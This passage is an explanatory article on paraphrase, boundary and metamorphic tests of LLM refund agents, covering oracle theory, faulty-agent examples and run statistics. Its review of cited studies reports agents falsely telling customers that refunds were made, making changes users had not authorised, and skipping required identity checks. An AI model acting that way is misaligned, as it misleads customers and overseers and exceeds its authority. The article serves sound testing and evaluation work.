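# Paraphrase, boundary and metamorphic tests for LLM agents: how they are built and what each catches

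## The three tests and the problem they address

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a function that looks up an order or one that issues a refund. Three kinds of test check whether an agent follows its rules. A paraphrase test rewords a request and checks that the outcome stays the same. A boundary test sends a request on one side of a limit in the rules and checks for the outcome the rules require there. In a metamorphic test, the tester changes a request, knowing beforehand how the change should affect the outcome, and compares the outcomes of the two versions. All three come from conventional software testing. Paraphrase and metamorphic tests work even when nobody has written down the correct output.

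### One task, from request to reply

A shop might let its agent refund up to and including $500 per order without approval and require it to send larger totals to a manager. A customer asks for a refund on a $480 order. The agent receives her message together with its policy, the rules it must follow. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) locates such rules in the agent's prompt, the code of its tools and the knowledge base it consults. The model then produces a tool call, a structured instruction such as "look up order 1182", and software outside the model executes the call and returns the result. Another call issues the refund and writes a record to the shop's database. The records and settings that the calls leave behind make up the end state. Finally, the agent replies to the customer, telling her what it has done. Mistakes can be expensive because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a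 refund or a cancellation may not be reversible.

### The test oracle problem

According to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), every test has an input, a program under test, an output and an oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. If a leap-year function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle needs some source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year.

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues. The paper defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of stimuli and observations to true or false, so an oracle may give no verdict on some sequences. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct; an unsound oracle lets faults through. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct; an incomplete oracle raises false alarms, which report failures when the system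 did nothing wrong. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour, especially without a person checking every output.

For LLM agents, comparing an output with a stored answer often fails. The same query can produce different but equally acceptable responses, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) therefore describes correctness in terms of distributions of outputs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that differences in software and hardware can change outputs even when the model always picks its most probable next word. Developers also tend to state requirements loosely, for instance that the model should be helpful. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that failures are so sparse and so sensitive to phrasing that real confidence often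 takes millions of inputs, far more than people can label by hand.

The refund rule is easy to apply by comparison, since anyone can work out that $480 calls for a direct refund. Testing it takes work because customers can phrase the request in many ways, and the order histories and conversations around it vary.

### Three tests of the refund rule

| Test | Input or inputs | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
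| Paraphrase | "Please refund order 1182, which came to $480." Then, in a fresh session: "Could I have my money back for order 1182? The total was $480." | The same end state after both messages |
| Boundary, refund side | A request to refund an order of exactly $500.00 | The agent refunds $500.00 itself |
| Boundary, manager side | A request to refund an order of $500.01 | The agent refunds nothing and passes the request to a manager |
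| Metamorphic | A request to refund an order, then the same request for an order that differs only in its higher total | If the first request goes to a manager, so does the second |

The second message in the paraphrase test is a paraphrase variant, which rewords the first message but keeps everything that determines the correct outcome. Here that means the order, the amount and the wish for a refund. If the agent gives a refund for one message and refers the other to a manager, it has handled at least one of them wrongly. The wording may not be the cause, since the agent can also respond differently to the same message on different runs, so a careful tester runs each message several times.

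For the boundary test, Lin and colleagues define a boundary as a division of requests into two groups, called sides, that the agent must handle differently. The threshold is the value at which the required outcome changes. In the refund rule it is $500, and the words "up to and including" put exactly $500.00 on the refund side. Which side a request falls on can depend on earlier events as well as the amount in the message. Lin and colleagues give the example of a bank agent that may raise a card's daily cash limit only once in 24 hours, so the same request is allowed before the first increase and forbidden after it. Earlier events also matter under the refund rule because the limit applies to the total refunded on each order. If a customer has already received $300 back on an order, a second $300 refund would bring the total to $600, so a manager must decide.

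The metamorphic test in the table does not use the $500 figure, so a tester who knew only that an upper limit exists could run it.

### The formal definition

Let *f* be the system under test and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ two or more inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication from an input relation *R*ᵢ to an output relation *R*ₒ:

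*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

A violation is a case in which *R*ᵢ holds and *R*ₒ does not. To run a test, the tester takes a source input *x*₁, transforms it into a follow-up input *x*₂ so that the pair satisfies *R*ᵢ, runs the system on both, and checks *R*ₒ. Everything outside the transformation stays fixed. Cho and colleagues kept the instructions in the prompt the same. When the system is an agent, the policy, the tools and the database's starting state must also stay the same.

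The paraphrase test is the special case in which *R*ᵢ is "*x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁" and *R*ₒ is equality, *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂). Relations that require the outcome to stay the same are called invariance relations. Cho and colleagues give an example in which a version of GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The model answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to a paraphrase. The two answers cannot both be right, so the test reveals a fault even if no one knows the correct answer.

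The refund test with the higher total uses an inequality. Write *t*(*x*) for the order total in request *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be 1 if the agent passes the request to a manager and 0 if it pays the refund itself. Then, for requests alike in everything else,

*t*(*x*₁) < *t*(*x*₂) ⇒ *m*(*x*₁) ≤ *m*(*x*₂)

This is a directional relation, which means it specifies which way the outcome may or must change. It rules out one of the four possible pairs of outcomes, in which the request with the smaller total goes to a manager and the one with the larger total gets a direct refund.

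The implication also explains one kind of false alarm. If a rewording drops the order number, *x*₂ is no longer a paraphrase of *x*₁, so *R*ᵢ is false and a difference in outcome is not evidence of a fault in the agent.

Boundary tests need something more, a stated expected outcome for the request. Suppose a tester required only that $500.00 and $500.01 lead to different outcomes. An agent that sent the $500.00 request to a manager and paid out $500.01 would pass. Nor can a tester recover the missing information by watching the system, as a method from Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, makes clear. They search for boundaries without a specification by computing, for two inputs *a* and *b* of a program *P*, the quotient

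*d*ₒ(*P*(*a*), *P*(*b*)) / *d*ᵢ(*a*, *b*)

where *d*ₒ measures the distance between outputs and *d*ᵢ the distance between inputs. A high value marks inputs that lie close together and produce very different outputs. Applied to a refund agent that wrongly switches to the manager at $450, the quotient would peak at $450. It locates the boundary that the agent has, and only the policy tells where the boundary ought to be.

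An agent can fail a test without breaking any rule if the test's expected outcome doesn't come from the agent's prompt, tool code or knowledge base. Lin and colleagues examined tests that AgentEval, an earlier tool, had generated for agents in four domains of the customer-service benchmark τ³-bench. In 22.0% to 36.0% of the tests, depending on the domain, the expected behaviour came only from the general knowledge of the model driving the agent. Most of these behaviours were conversational habits, such as asking for a missing value. An LLM labelled the tests, so the percentages are approximate.

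### Origins in software testing

Boundary testing is the oldest of the three. Glenford Myers described boundary value analysis informally in 1979, and at about the same time Lee White and Edward Cohen developed a more formal version, domain testing. Both methods assume that inputs fall into regions the program treats alike, and that programmers make many of their mistakes at the edges of those regions, for example by writing "less than" where the specification requires "at most". *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) summarises White and Cohen's strategy as placing *N* tests on a border and one near it, where *N* is the number of input dimensions. The refund rule has one dimension, the total, so the strategy gives one test at $500.00 and one near it.

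The early evidence for boundary value analysis was mixed. Dobslaw and colleagues cite a study by Hamlet and Taylor in which random testing did better. They also cite later work, including Reid's on a real software project, in which boundary value analysis found more faults. They repeat Myers's warning that there is no set procedure for finding the boundaries. That remains true for complex inputs, where, according to *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026), specifications are often incomplete and people have to interpret them.

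Metamorphic testing dates from a 1998 technical report. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) observed that testers usually discard a test once the program has passed it, and proposed deriving new tests from the ones that pass. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check whether a path is the shortest. But if the connections run both ways, swapping the start and the destination must give the same distance. A program with a certain updating error gives two different distances.

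In another example, the follow-up test depends on the source output. A faulty search program correctly finds the number 25 at position 6 of a sorted list. The tester then has it search for the numbers at positions 5 and 7, and it finds neither. To cover such cases, Zheng and colleagues define a relation more broadly, so that it can link any combination of inputs and outputs.

Chen and colleagues added the practical restriction that tests run on a live system should not modify its database. Sending real refund requests to a live agent would violate this restriction, so agent tests usually run on a copy of the system that the tester can reset.

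*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended this kind of testing to language models with CheckList, a method that has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple example with a known answer, and is the closest of the three to a boundary test. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the prediction alone, and a directional expectation test changes it in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction. Ribeiro and colleagues took both from metamorphic testing. They tested programs that rate the sentiment of tweets about airlines. Replacing one place name with another changed one commercial model's prediction in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should never make a tweet more positive, yet the same model's score rose in 34.6% of cases. Those models date from 2019, so the figures are weak evidence about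 current ones. The design has lasted because invariance and directional expectation tests don't need labelled data.

### Reply, tool calls and end state

Ribeiro and colleagues could compare a sentiment model's outputs directly because each output is a label or a score. An agent writes a reply, makes tool calls and changes records, so a tester has to decide which of these to treat as the output, *f*(*x*).

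The agent's reply is the easiest part of a run to read and the least reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 recorded runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that grades each run by its end state. Some failed runs were what Advani calls false successes, where the agent reports something that didn't happen, such as telling a customer that a refund has gone to her card when the database has no record of it. Advani identified these by matching phrases in the closing message, and a manual check of 200 runs agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail, or about a tenth of all runs in each. In telecom, where the simulated user could check the state independently, the share was 3%.

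A paraphrase test that compared only replies would pass an agent that promised $480 both times but never paid it. Having a language model read the conversation and decide whether the test passes (an LLM judge) did not solve this problem in Advani's data. None of the five judge models, with any of the prompts tried, scored above 0.65 on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and confident closing language misled them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found, however, that its judge could generally spot claims that the tool calls contradicted, such as an email announcing an attachment that the call did not contain.

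Tool calls show what the agent did if the tester checks the arguments as well as the tool's name. In an example from *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), an agent that should have answered a calendar invitation with "tentative" called the right tool but passed "accept". The equivalent here would be a refund call for the correct order with the wrong amount. But requiring two runs to make identical calls would be too strict, because one run may harmlessly look up the order twice.

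Such detours don't affect the end state, so it is the natural thing to compare in a paraphrase test. The result can depend on how much of the end state the tester examines. A refund agent that correctly pays $480 but also cancels the customer's other order would pass a check of the payment alone and fail a comparison of the whole database. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 2,211 runs by 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, scored both for reaching the user's goal and for making changes the user had not authorised. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change. Ambiguous requests inflate that figure, because the agent should have asked a question before acting on them. Any change therefore counted against it, while the goal automatically counted as met. Without these requests, the share is 4.1%.

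Even a complete comparison of end states doesn't show how the agent reached them. An agent that skips a required identity check before a refund can still leave the correct records. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark had counted as successes. Tests therefore need to check the tool calls and the conversation for rules about procedure, and the reply for rules about what the customer must be told.

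The expected end state can be wrong. In the kind of benchmark that *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines, the oracle derives this state by replaying a reference solution in the same environment, and a fault in that code distorts every verdict. The study therefore tests the oracle itself. Scoring a run must not change the state being checked, scoring it twice must give the same verdict, and the order in which runs are scored must not affect the results. The last two requirements are invariance relations, applied to the oracle instead of the agent.

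## What each test can detect: reasoning from known faults

A tester who knows exactly what is wrong with an agent can work out, without running any tests, which ones would reveal the fault. Each of the six faulty agents below deviates in one way from the refund rule, which limits refunds to $500 per order.

1. The agent refuses to pay exactly $500.00 and sends the request to a manager, as if the limit were "less than $500".
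2. The agent applies a limit of $450.
3. The agent ignores the limit and pays every refund itself.
4. The agent pays any amount when the customer writes "reimburse".
5. The agent sends $600 to a manager but pays $1,000 itself. This could happen if the code that checks the limit stopped reading "1,000" at the comma and took it for 1.
6. The agent checks each request separately, so it pays two $300 refunds on one order.

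In all other respects the agents follow the rule. Assume for now that each agent always treats the same input in the same way.

### The tests and their results

In every test, the outcome of interest is whether the agent pays the refund itself or sends the request to a manager.

The paraphrase test uses two pairs of messages, one about a $480 order and the other about a $600 order. In each pair, one message asks the agent to "refund" the order and the other asks it to "reimburse" the customer for it. The boundary tests all use the word "refund". The agent should pay refunds of $499.99 and $500.00 itself and send a $500.01 request to a manager.

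The last two items in the set are metamorphic relations. One is directional and says that a larger amount must never turn a referral to a manager into a direct refund. The tester applies it to $480 and $600, then to $600 and $1,000, again with the word "refund".

The other relation is that splitting a request must not release more money. Taken literally, it would raise a false alarm against a correct agent. If a customer asks for $600 at once, a correct agent sends the request to a manager and pays nothing itself. If she asks for $300 and then for another $300 on the same order, it rightly pays the first $300 and sends only the second request to a manager. Splitting has released $300 more without any breach of the rule. The relation therefore has to concern the whole sum. Let *m*(*a*) be 1 if the agent sends a request for amount *a* to a manager, and let *m*(*b* | *a*) be 1 if it does so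 with a request for *b* that follows a request for *a* on the same order. Then

*m*(*a* + *b*) = 1 ⇒ *m*(*a*) = 1 or *m*(*b* | *a*) = 1

If the full amount needs a manager's approval, the customer must not be able to collect all of it in parts without that approval. The test uses two $300 requests, both containing the word "refund".

| Faulty agent | Paraphrase pair, $480 | Paraphrase pair, $600 | Boundary tests | Larger amount | Split request |
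|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses at exactly $500 | Missed | Missed | Caught at $500.00 | Missed | Missed |
| 2. Limit of $450 | Missed | Missed | Caught at $499.99 and $500.00 | Missed | Missed |
| 3. Ignores the limit | Missed | Missed | Caught at $500.01 | Missed | Missed |
| 4. Pays any amount on "reimburse" | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 5. Refers $600, pays $1,000 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
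| 6. Pays $300 twice on one order | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

In 19 of the table's 24 misses, the input does not trigger the fault, so the agent behaves correctly. In the other five, the agent makes a mistake, but its outcomes still satisfy the relation.

For a $480 refund, five of the agents correctly pay under both wordings. The agent with the $450 limit wrongly sends both messages to a manager, but the outcomes match, so it passes the paraphrase test.

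At $600, the paraphrase pair catches the "reimburse" fault because the agent refers one message and pays the other. The agent that ignores the limit pays both, and the remaining four agents correctly refer both. A paraphrase test can't catch the other five faults at any amount, because none of them depends on how the customer words the request.

The boundary tests catch the three faults that affect totals near $500. The agent that ignores the limit fails only at $500.01. The agent that refuses at exactly $500 and the agent with the $450 limit both fail at $500.00, but only the one with the $450 limit also fails at $499.99. The "reimburse" agent passes because all three messages say "refund". The agent that pays $1,000 passes because no test uses a total near that amount, and the agent that pays $300 twice passes because every test starts with a new order.

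The relation about larger amounts catches the agent that refers $600 and pays $1,000. It cannot catch a limit in the wrong place, because an agent that switches from paying to referring at $450, or just below $500, or never, still treats larger amounts at least as strictly as smaller ones. The "reimburse" agent passes because both messages use the word "refund". If both used "reimburse", it would pay both and still satisfy the relation. The agent that pays $300 twice also passes, because it handles each request correctly on its own.

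Splitting the request catches that last agent, which refers a $600 request to a manager but pays both halves when they are requested separately. The agents that refuse at exactly $500, apply a $450 limit or pay $1,000 still keep a running total for the order, so they correctly send the second $300 request to a manager and pass the test. So does the "reimburse" agent, as long as the messages say "refund". The agent that ignores the limit also passes, because the relation only restricts how an agent handles the halves if it refers the full $600 request, and this agent pays that request itself.

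### Why consistent errors pass

The $450 agent's success in the paraphrase test is an instance of a general limit. Let *X* be a set of wordings of one request. As paraphrases of each other, they all have the same correct outcome, *c*. Suppose the agent gives one outcome, *a*, to all of them. For any two wordings *x*₁ and *x*₂ in *X*,

*f*(*x*₁) = *a* = *f*(*x*₂)

so the invariance relation holds for every pair. The proof never mentions *c*. It works equally well if *a* = *c*, when the agent is always right, and if *a* ≠ *c*, when it is always wrong. A thousand more paraphrases would not change this.

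If an agent gives the same outcome for every wording of a request, it is right on all of them or wrong on all of them, and checking one wording against the policy shows which. A tester with 50 wordings therefore needs only one known answer, provided that the wordings all make the same request and the agent doesn't vary between runs.

Other metamorphic relations have the same limit. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines a relation as a necessary property of the function the program should compute. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) states that if the program is correct on the inputs, the relation holds. The converse does not follow, because an incorrect program can also satisfy the relation.

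*A Passing Test Is Not a Pass*, an account by a software tester, describes a fault in the search function of a television programme guide. The search matched parts of words, so "old" returned the film *Goldeneye*. The tester first tried two metamorphic relations, and both held. The first was that "Old House" should return fewer results than "Old". The second was that "OLD", "Old" and "old" should return the same results, which held because *Goldeneye* appeared in all three lists. The fault showed up in a direct check on a single search, which required that no title match only inside a longer word.

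For the relation about larger amounts, one can count the errors that get through. Three amounts allow 2³ = 8 patterns of outcomes. At $499.99, $500.00 and $500.01, only four patterns never go from a referral back to a refund as the amount rises:

| $499.99 | $500.00 | $500.01 | Agent with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Refund | Manager | Correct agent |
| Refund | Manager | Manager | Refuses at exactly $500 |
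| Manager | Manager | Manager | Limit of $450 |
| Refund | Refund | Refund | Ignores the limit |

With *n* amounts there are 2ⁿ patterns, and *n* + 1 of them satisfy the relation. For ten amounts, the relation rules out 1,013 of the 1,023 wrong patterns. The ten wrong patterns it allows all put the limit in the wrong place, which is the kind of mistake boundary testing was invented to find. Testers can study how often agents make such consistent mistakes by comparing test results with known answers.

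### Combining tests

A tester might look for a misplaced limit with a relation that requires the outcome to differ across $500. Applied to $500.00 and $500.01, this relation catches faults 1 to 3, because agents that refuse at exactly $500, apply a $450 limit or ignore the limit treat both amounts alike. However, an agent with the two outcomes swapped would still pass. If the tester compared $499.99 with $500.01 instead, the agent that refuses at exactly $500 would also pass.

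Adding the relation about larger amounts removes the swapped agent. The two conditions

*m*(500.00) ≠ *m*(500.01) and *m*(500.00) ≤ *m*(500.01)

have only one solution, *m*(500.00) = 0 and *m*(500.01) = 1, which is the correct behaviour. Neither relation names the correct outcome for any request, but together they determine it. The tester saves no work this way. Writing the two relations takes knowledge of the threshold, which amounts it includes and which side needs a manager, and a boundary test needs nothing more.

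When the correct outcomes are known, checking them directly catches every fault that checking a relation on the same inputs would catch. By the definition in *Datamorphic Testing*, the relation holds whenever both outcomes are correct, so a violation means that at least one direct check would also have failed. A direct test at $1,000 would catch the agent that pays that amount, and a direct test of two $300 requests would catch the agent that pays both. For the refund rule, the relations only suggest which inputs to try. They are more useful for rules whose correct outcome is hard to establish, such as one that sends "serious" complaints to a manager.

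The "reimburse" fault calls for combining inputs. The agent's behaviour depends on both the wording and the amount:

| | "Refund" | "Reimburse" |
|---|---|---|
| $500 or less | Pays (correct) | Pays (correct) |
| More than $500 | Refers to a manager (correct) | Pays (wrong) |

Only one of the four cells contains a mistake, so any test that reveals it must include a request to "reimburse" more than $500. A tester who tries many wordings at $480, or many amounts with the word "refund", never reaches that cell. Running the boundary tests in both wordings takes six messages instead of three, and the request to "reimburse" $500.01 exposes the fault. The relation about larger amounts also exposes it if the tester changes the wording along with the amount, because the agent refers a "refund" of $600 but pays a "reimbursement" of $1,000.

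Combining ten wordings, three amounts and two order histories gives 60 tests, and none of them helps if "reimburse" isn't among the ten wordings. Chen and colleagues kept the number down by starting from errors that programs of a given type commonly contain. One of their examples is a program that solves a system of linear equations by elimination, which has to choose a coefficient, called the pivot, to work with at each step. To look for errors in this choice, the tester swaps two of the equations. The solution should stay the same, but a faulty program may choose a different pivot and return a different answer. The test can miss some of these errors, because a relation can only reveal a fault that affects the two runs differently.

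*GenMorph* (2023) gives another reason for using several relations. A relation applies only to inputs that satisfy its input condition, so a single relation is unlikely to catch every incorrect run, and relations with different input conditions may complement each other. Fu and colleagues turn this idea into a standard for sufficient testing, which requires each source input to take part in at least *k* relations that expect different kinds of relationship between the outputs. In their experiments on seven conventional programs, test suites that scored higher on the resulting measure usually detected more faults.

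For the refund agent, a tester could start with a "refund" request for $600. Rewording it with "reimburse" catches fault 4, raising it to $1,000 catches fault 5, and splitting it into two requests catches fault 6. Together with the three boundary tests for faults 1 to 3, these tests cover all six faults, partly because the faults were known beforehand. For faults nobody has thought of, *A Passing Test Is Not a Pass* recommends trying each relation with several kinds of change and several values. For example, a tester could raise an order's total by adding an item, increasing a quantity or choosing a more expensive product.

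### Chance disagreement between runs

An agent can behave differently on the same input, even under settings meant to remove randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks, using three open-weight models and ten runs per task in each configuration. At temperature 0, where the model picks the most probable next word, the share of tasks solved still varied from one pass through the tasks to the next. The paper attributes this to the software that runs the models, including rounding in its arithmetic and the way it groups requests into batches.

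In one of their examples, two runs with the same input at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. One run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and later inserted its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. A difference in wording as small as those in a paraphrase test preceded opposite outcomes.

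To see how this affects a paraphrase test, suppose that each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two runs disagree if the first succeeds and the second fails, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. They therefore disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

If an agent is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9), 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of paraphrase pairs will violate invariance even if the wording has no effect. This calculation treats all failures as the same outcome. If failed runs can also differ from each other, for example by refunding different wrong amounts, the figure rises to at most 1 − *p*² = 19%.

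Larger groups of messages are more likely to produce a disagreement by chance. For an original and five paraphrases, the probability that all six runs agree is 0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶, or about 53%, so almost half of such groups would contain a disagreement.

Each of these violations reveals a failure that the rewording did not cause, which is a reason to re-run the test before reporting a violation.

Directional relations can be less sensitive to chance, depending on the amounts. Suppose the agent has a 10% error rate at each amount. With $480 and $600, a violation occurs only if the agent wrongly refers $480 and wrongly pays $600, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs. With $600 and $1,000, a violation occurs if the agent correctly refers $600 but wrongly pays $1,000, which happens in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs.

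### Why the unchanged message must also be repeated

The success rate *p* is unknown in practice, so a tester has to run the original message several times to find out how much disagreement chance alone produces. Suppose the original wording succeeds with probability *p*₁ = 0.9 and the paraphrase with *p*₂ = 0.8. One run of each disagrees with probability

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26

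The 26% disagreement between the two wordings is weak evidence that the wording matters, because runs of the same wording disagree almost as often. Two runs of the original disagree 18% of the time and two runs of the paraphrase 32%, which averages 25%. The excess over this average is always (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², here 0.01. The paraphrase doubles the failure rate from 10% to 20% but adds only one percentage point to the disagreement. Comparing the success rates of the two wordings works much better, since they differ by ten points. A tester who doesn't know the correct outcome can compare how often the agent refers each wording to a manager.

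Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, included this baseline. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times unchanged and also generating five paraphrases of its instructions. For a task with success rate *p*, their score for consistent outcomes is

(2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 2 × [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

which is one minus twice the chance disagreement. At *p* = 0.9 it equals 0.64. They found low consistency across all the models, including the newest. Estimates from five runs even tend to flatter an agent. If the true rate is 0.9, all five runs succeed 59% of the time, and the estimated score averages 0.71 instead of 0.64. A task on which the agent always fails also gets a perfect 1, so the score has the same blind spot as an invariance relation. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure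 consistency separately from accuracy.

The repeated message must be identical in every run. In the original version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer and writes new messages each time. Yao and colleagues consider this useful because it tests how the agent copes with different conversations about the same request. But two runs of one task can then differ because of the customer's wording as well as the agent's own randomness. To separate the two, a tester has to write the customer's messages in advance, which is hard for a long conversation because a sensible reply depends on what the agent has just said.

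### How many runs a test needs

For comparing two success rates, the usual approximation for the number of runs per wording is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when none exists, and 0.84 gives it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a drop from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs of each wording and 400 in total. A drop to 70% would take about 60 runs per wording, and a drop to 85% nearly 700. With five runs of each wording, the expected difference between 90% and 80% is half a success, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

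Bjarnason and colleagues made a similar calculation for whole benchmarks. At the typical variation they observed, detecting a two-percentage-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so the comparison requires about 4,500 attempts per agent.

A boundary test needs fewer runs because the tester knows the correct outcome, and one wrong refund is enough to show that the agent can break the rule. If a fault appears in a share *q* of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

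1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose the agent refuses a payment of exactly $500.00 in 20% of runs. One run reveals the fault with probability 20%, and three runs reveal it with probability 49%. Raising the probability to at least 95% takes 14 runs. Rarer faults need more runs to reach the same probability, with 29 for a fault that appears in 10% of runs, 59 for one in 5% and 299 for one in 1%.

A failure at $500.00 doesn't show that the threshold caused it. An agent that fails in 20% of its runs at any amount would also fail in 20% of its runs at $500.00. To attribute the failure to the threshold, the tester must compare the failure rate at $500.00 with the rate at an amount such as $300, which again requires the larger samples needed to compare two rates.

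*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. It also advises setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts, so that testers can't choose a standard the agent has already met.

Four hundred runs can be 400 repetitions of one request or 20 repetitions of 20 requests, and the two designs answer different questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average success rate over *M* randomly chosen tasks, with *N* runs each, as

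(τ² + *w*/*N*) / *M*

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance from run to run. More runs per task reduce only the *w* term. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of the correct value.

In a paraphrase test, 200 runs of each wording on one order show only whether "reimburse" matters for that order. To learn whether it matters for refund requests in general, the tester needs many different orders, each in both wordings. Comparing the wordings order by order removes the effect of some orders being harder than others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) pairs results this way to compare agent settings. It counts the successes on each task under both settings, then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank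 test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they tend to favor one setting.

In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original instructions and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with altered ones. The gap would be hard to explain by chance if the runs were independent, but each set of 160 comes from only 20 tasks, with two runs per setting. The alterations included irrelevant details and corrections partway through as well as paraphrases, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from paraphrasing alone.

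### Repeated success: pass^k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k* (read "pass hat *k*") to measure how consistently an agent handles the same request correctly, which an average success rate doesn't measure. It is the probability that all *k* independent runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The older pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but not a refund agent, which may have wrongly paid out money twice before getting it right on the third attempt.

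For a single task with success rate *p*, pass^*k* equals *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Across several tasks, pass^*k* is the average of each task's *p*ᵏ, which can be much higher than the average success rate raised to the power *k*. If an agent always succeeds on one task and always fails on another, its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 50%, whereas 0.5⁸ is 0.4%. Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%.

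To estimate pass^*k* for a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, Yao and colleagues calculate the share of all groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs and only one of them contains eight successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power gives a very different answer, 0.8⁸ = 16.8%.

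Milletarì and Kundu explain the difference. The formula based on groups is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repeated experiments. The power of the observed rate is too high on average, because lucky results raise it by more than unlucky ones lower it. If the agent's true success rate is 0.8, pass^8 is 16.8%, but the power formula with ten runs would give about 29% on average. But with ten runs and *k* = 8, the unbiased formula can only produce 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. *AgentWorld* interprets 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which reads too much into ten runs. A reliable estimate of pass^8 needs many more than eight runs per task.

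Results for newer models still show a wide gap between occasional and repeated success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports results from three attempts at each multi-stage analytical task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54.2% and all three times on 31.2%, so identical attempts produced both successes and failures on 11 tasks. On another group of 18 tasks, the model never succeeded. A test that checked only whether the attempts had the same outcome would give it a perfect score on that group, even though its pass^3 is zero.

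Because pass^*k* counts successes, it requires a known correct outcome. A tester who has one can also require it on all *k* paraphrases, instead of requiring only that the outcomes match. The agent with the $450 limit would then fail at $480, where it passed the invariance test. Milletarì and Kundu point out that when every run succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, although the true success rate may be below 1. With only 20 runs, all successful, a failure rate of nearly 14% is still compatible with the data at the 95% level.

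## Rewording experiments: how paraphrases are made and what they show

Comparing an agent's behaviour under two wordings is informative only if both ask for the same thing, and a small slip in writing the paraphrase can change the request. Many published experiments on agents also combine rewording with other changes, such as adding irrelevant details or contradictory instructions, which makes it hard to tell how much the wording matters.

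### Choosing the text to reword

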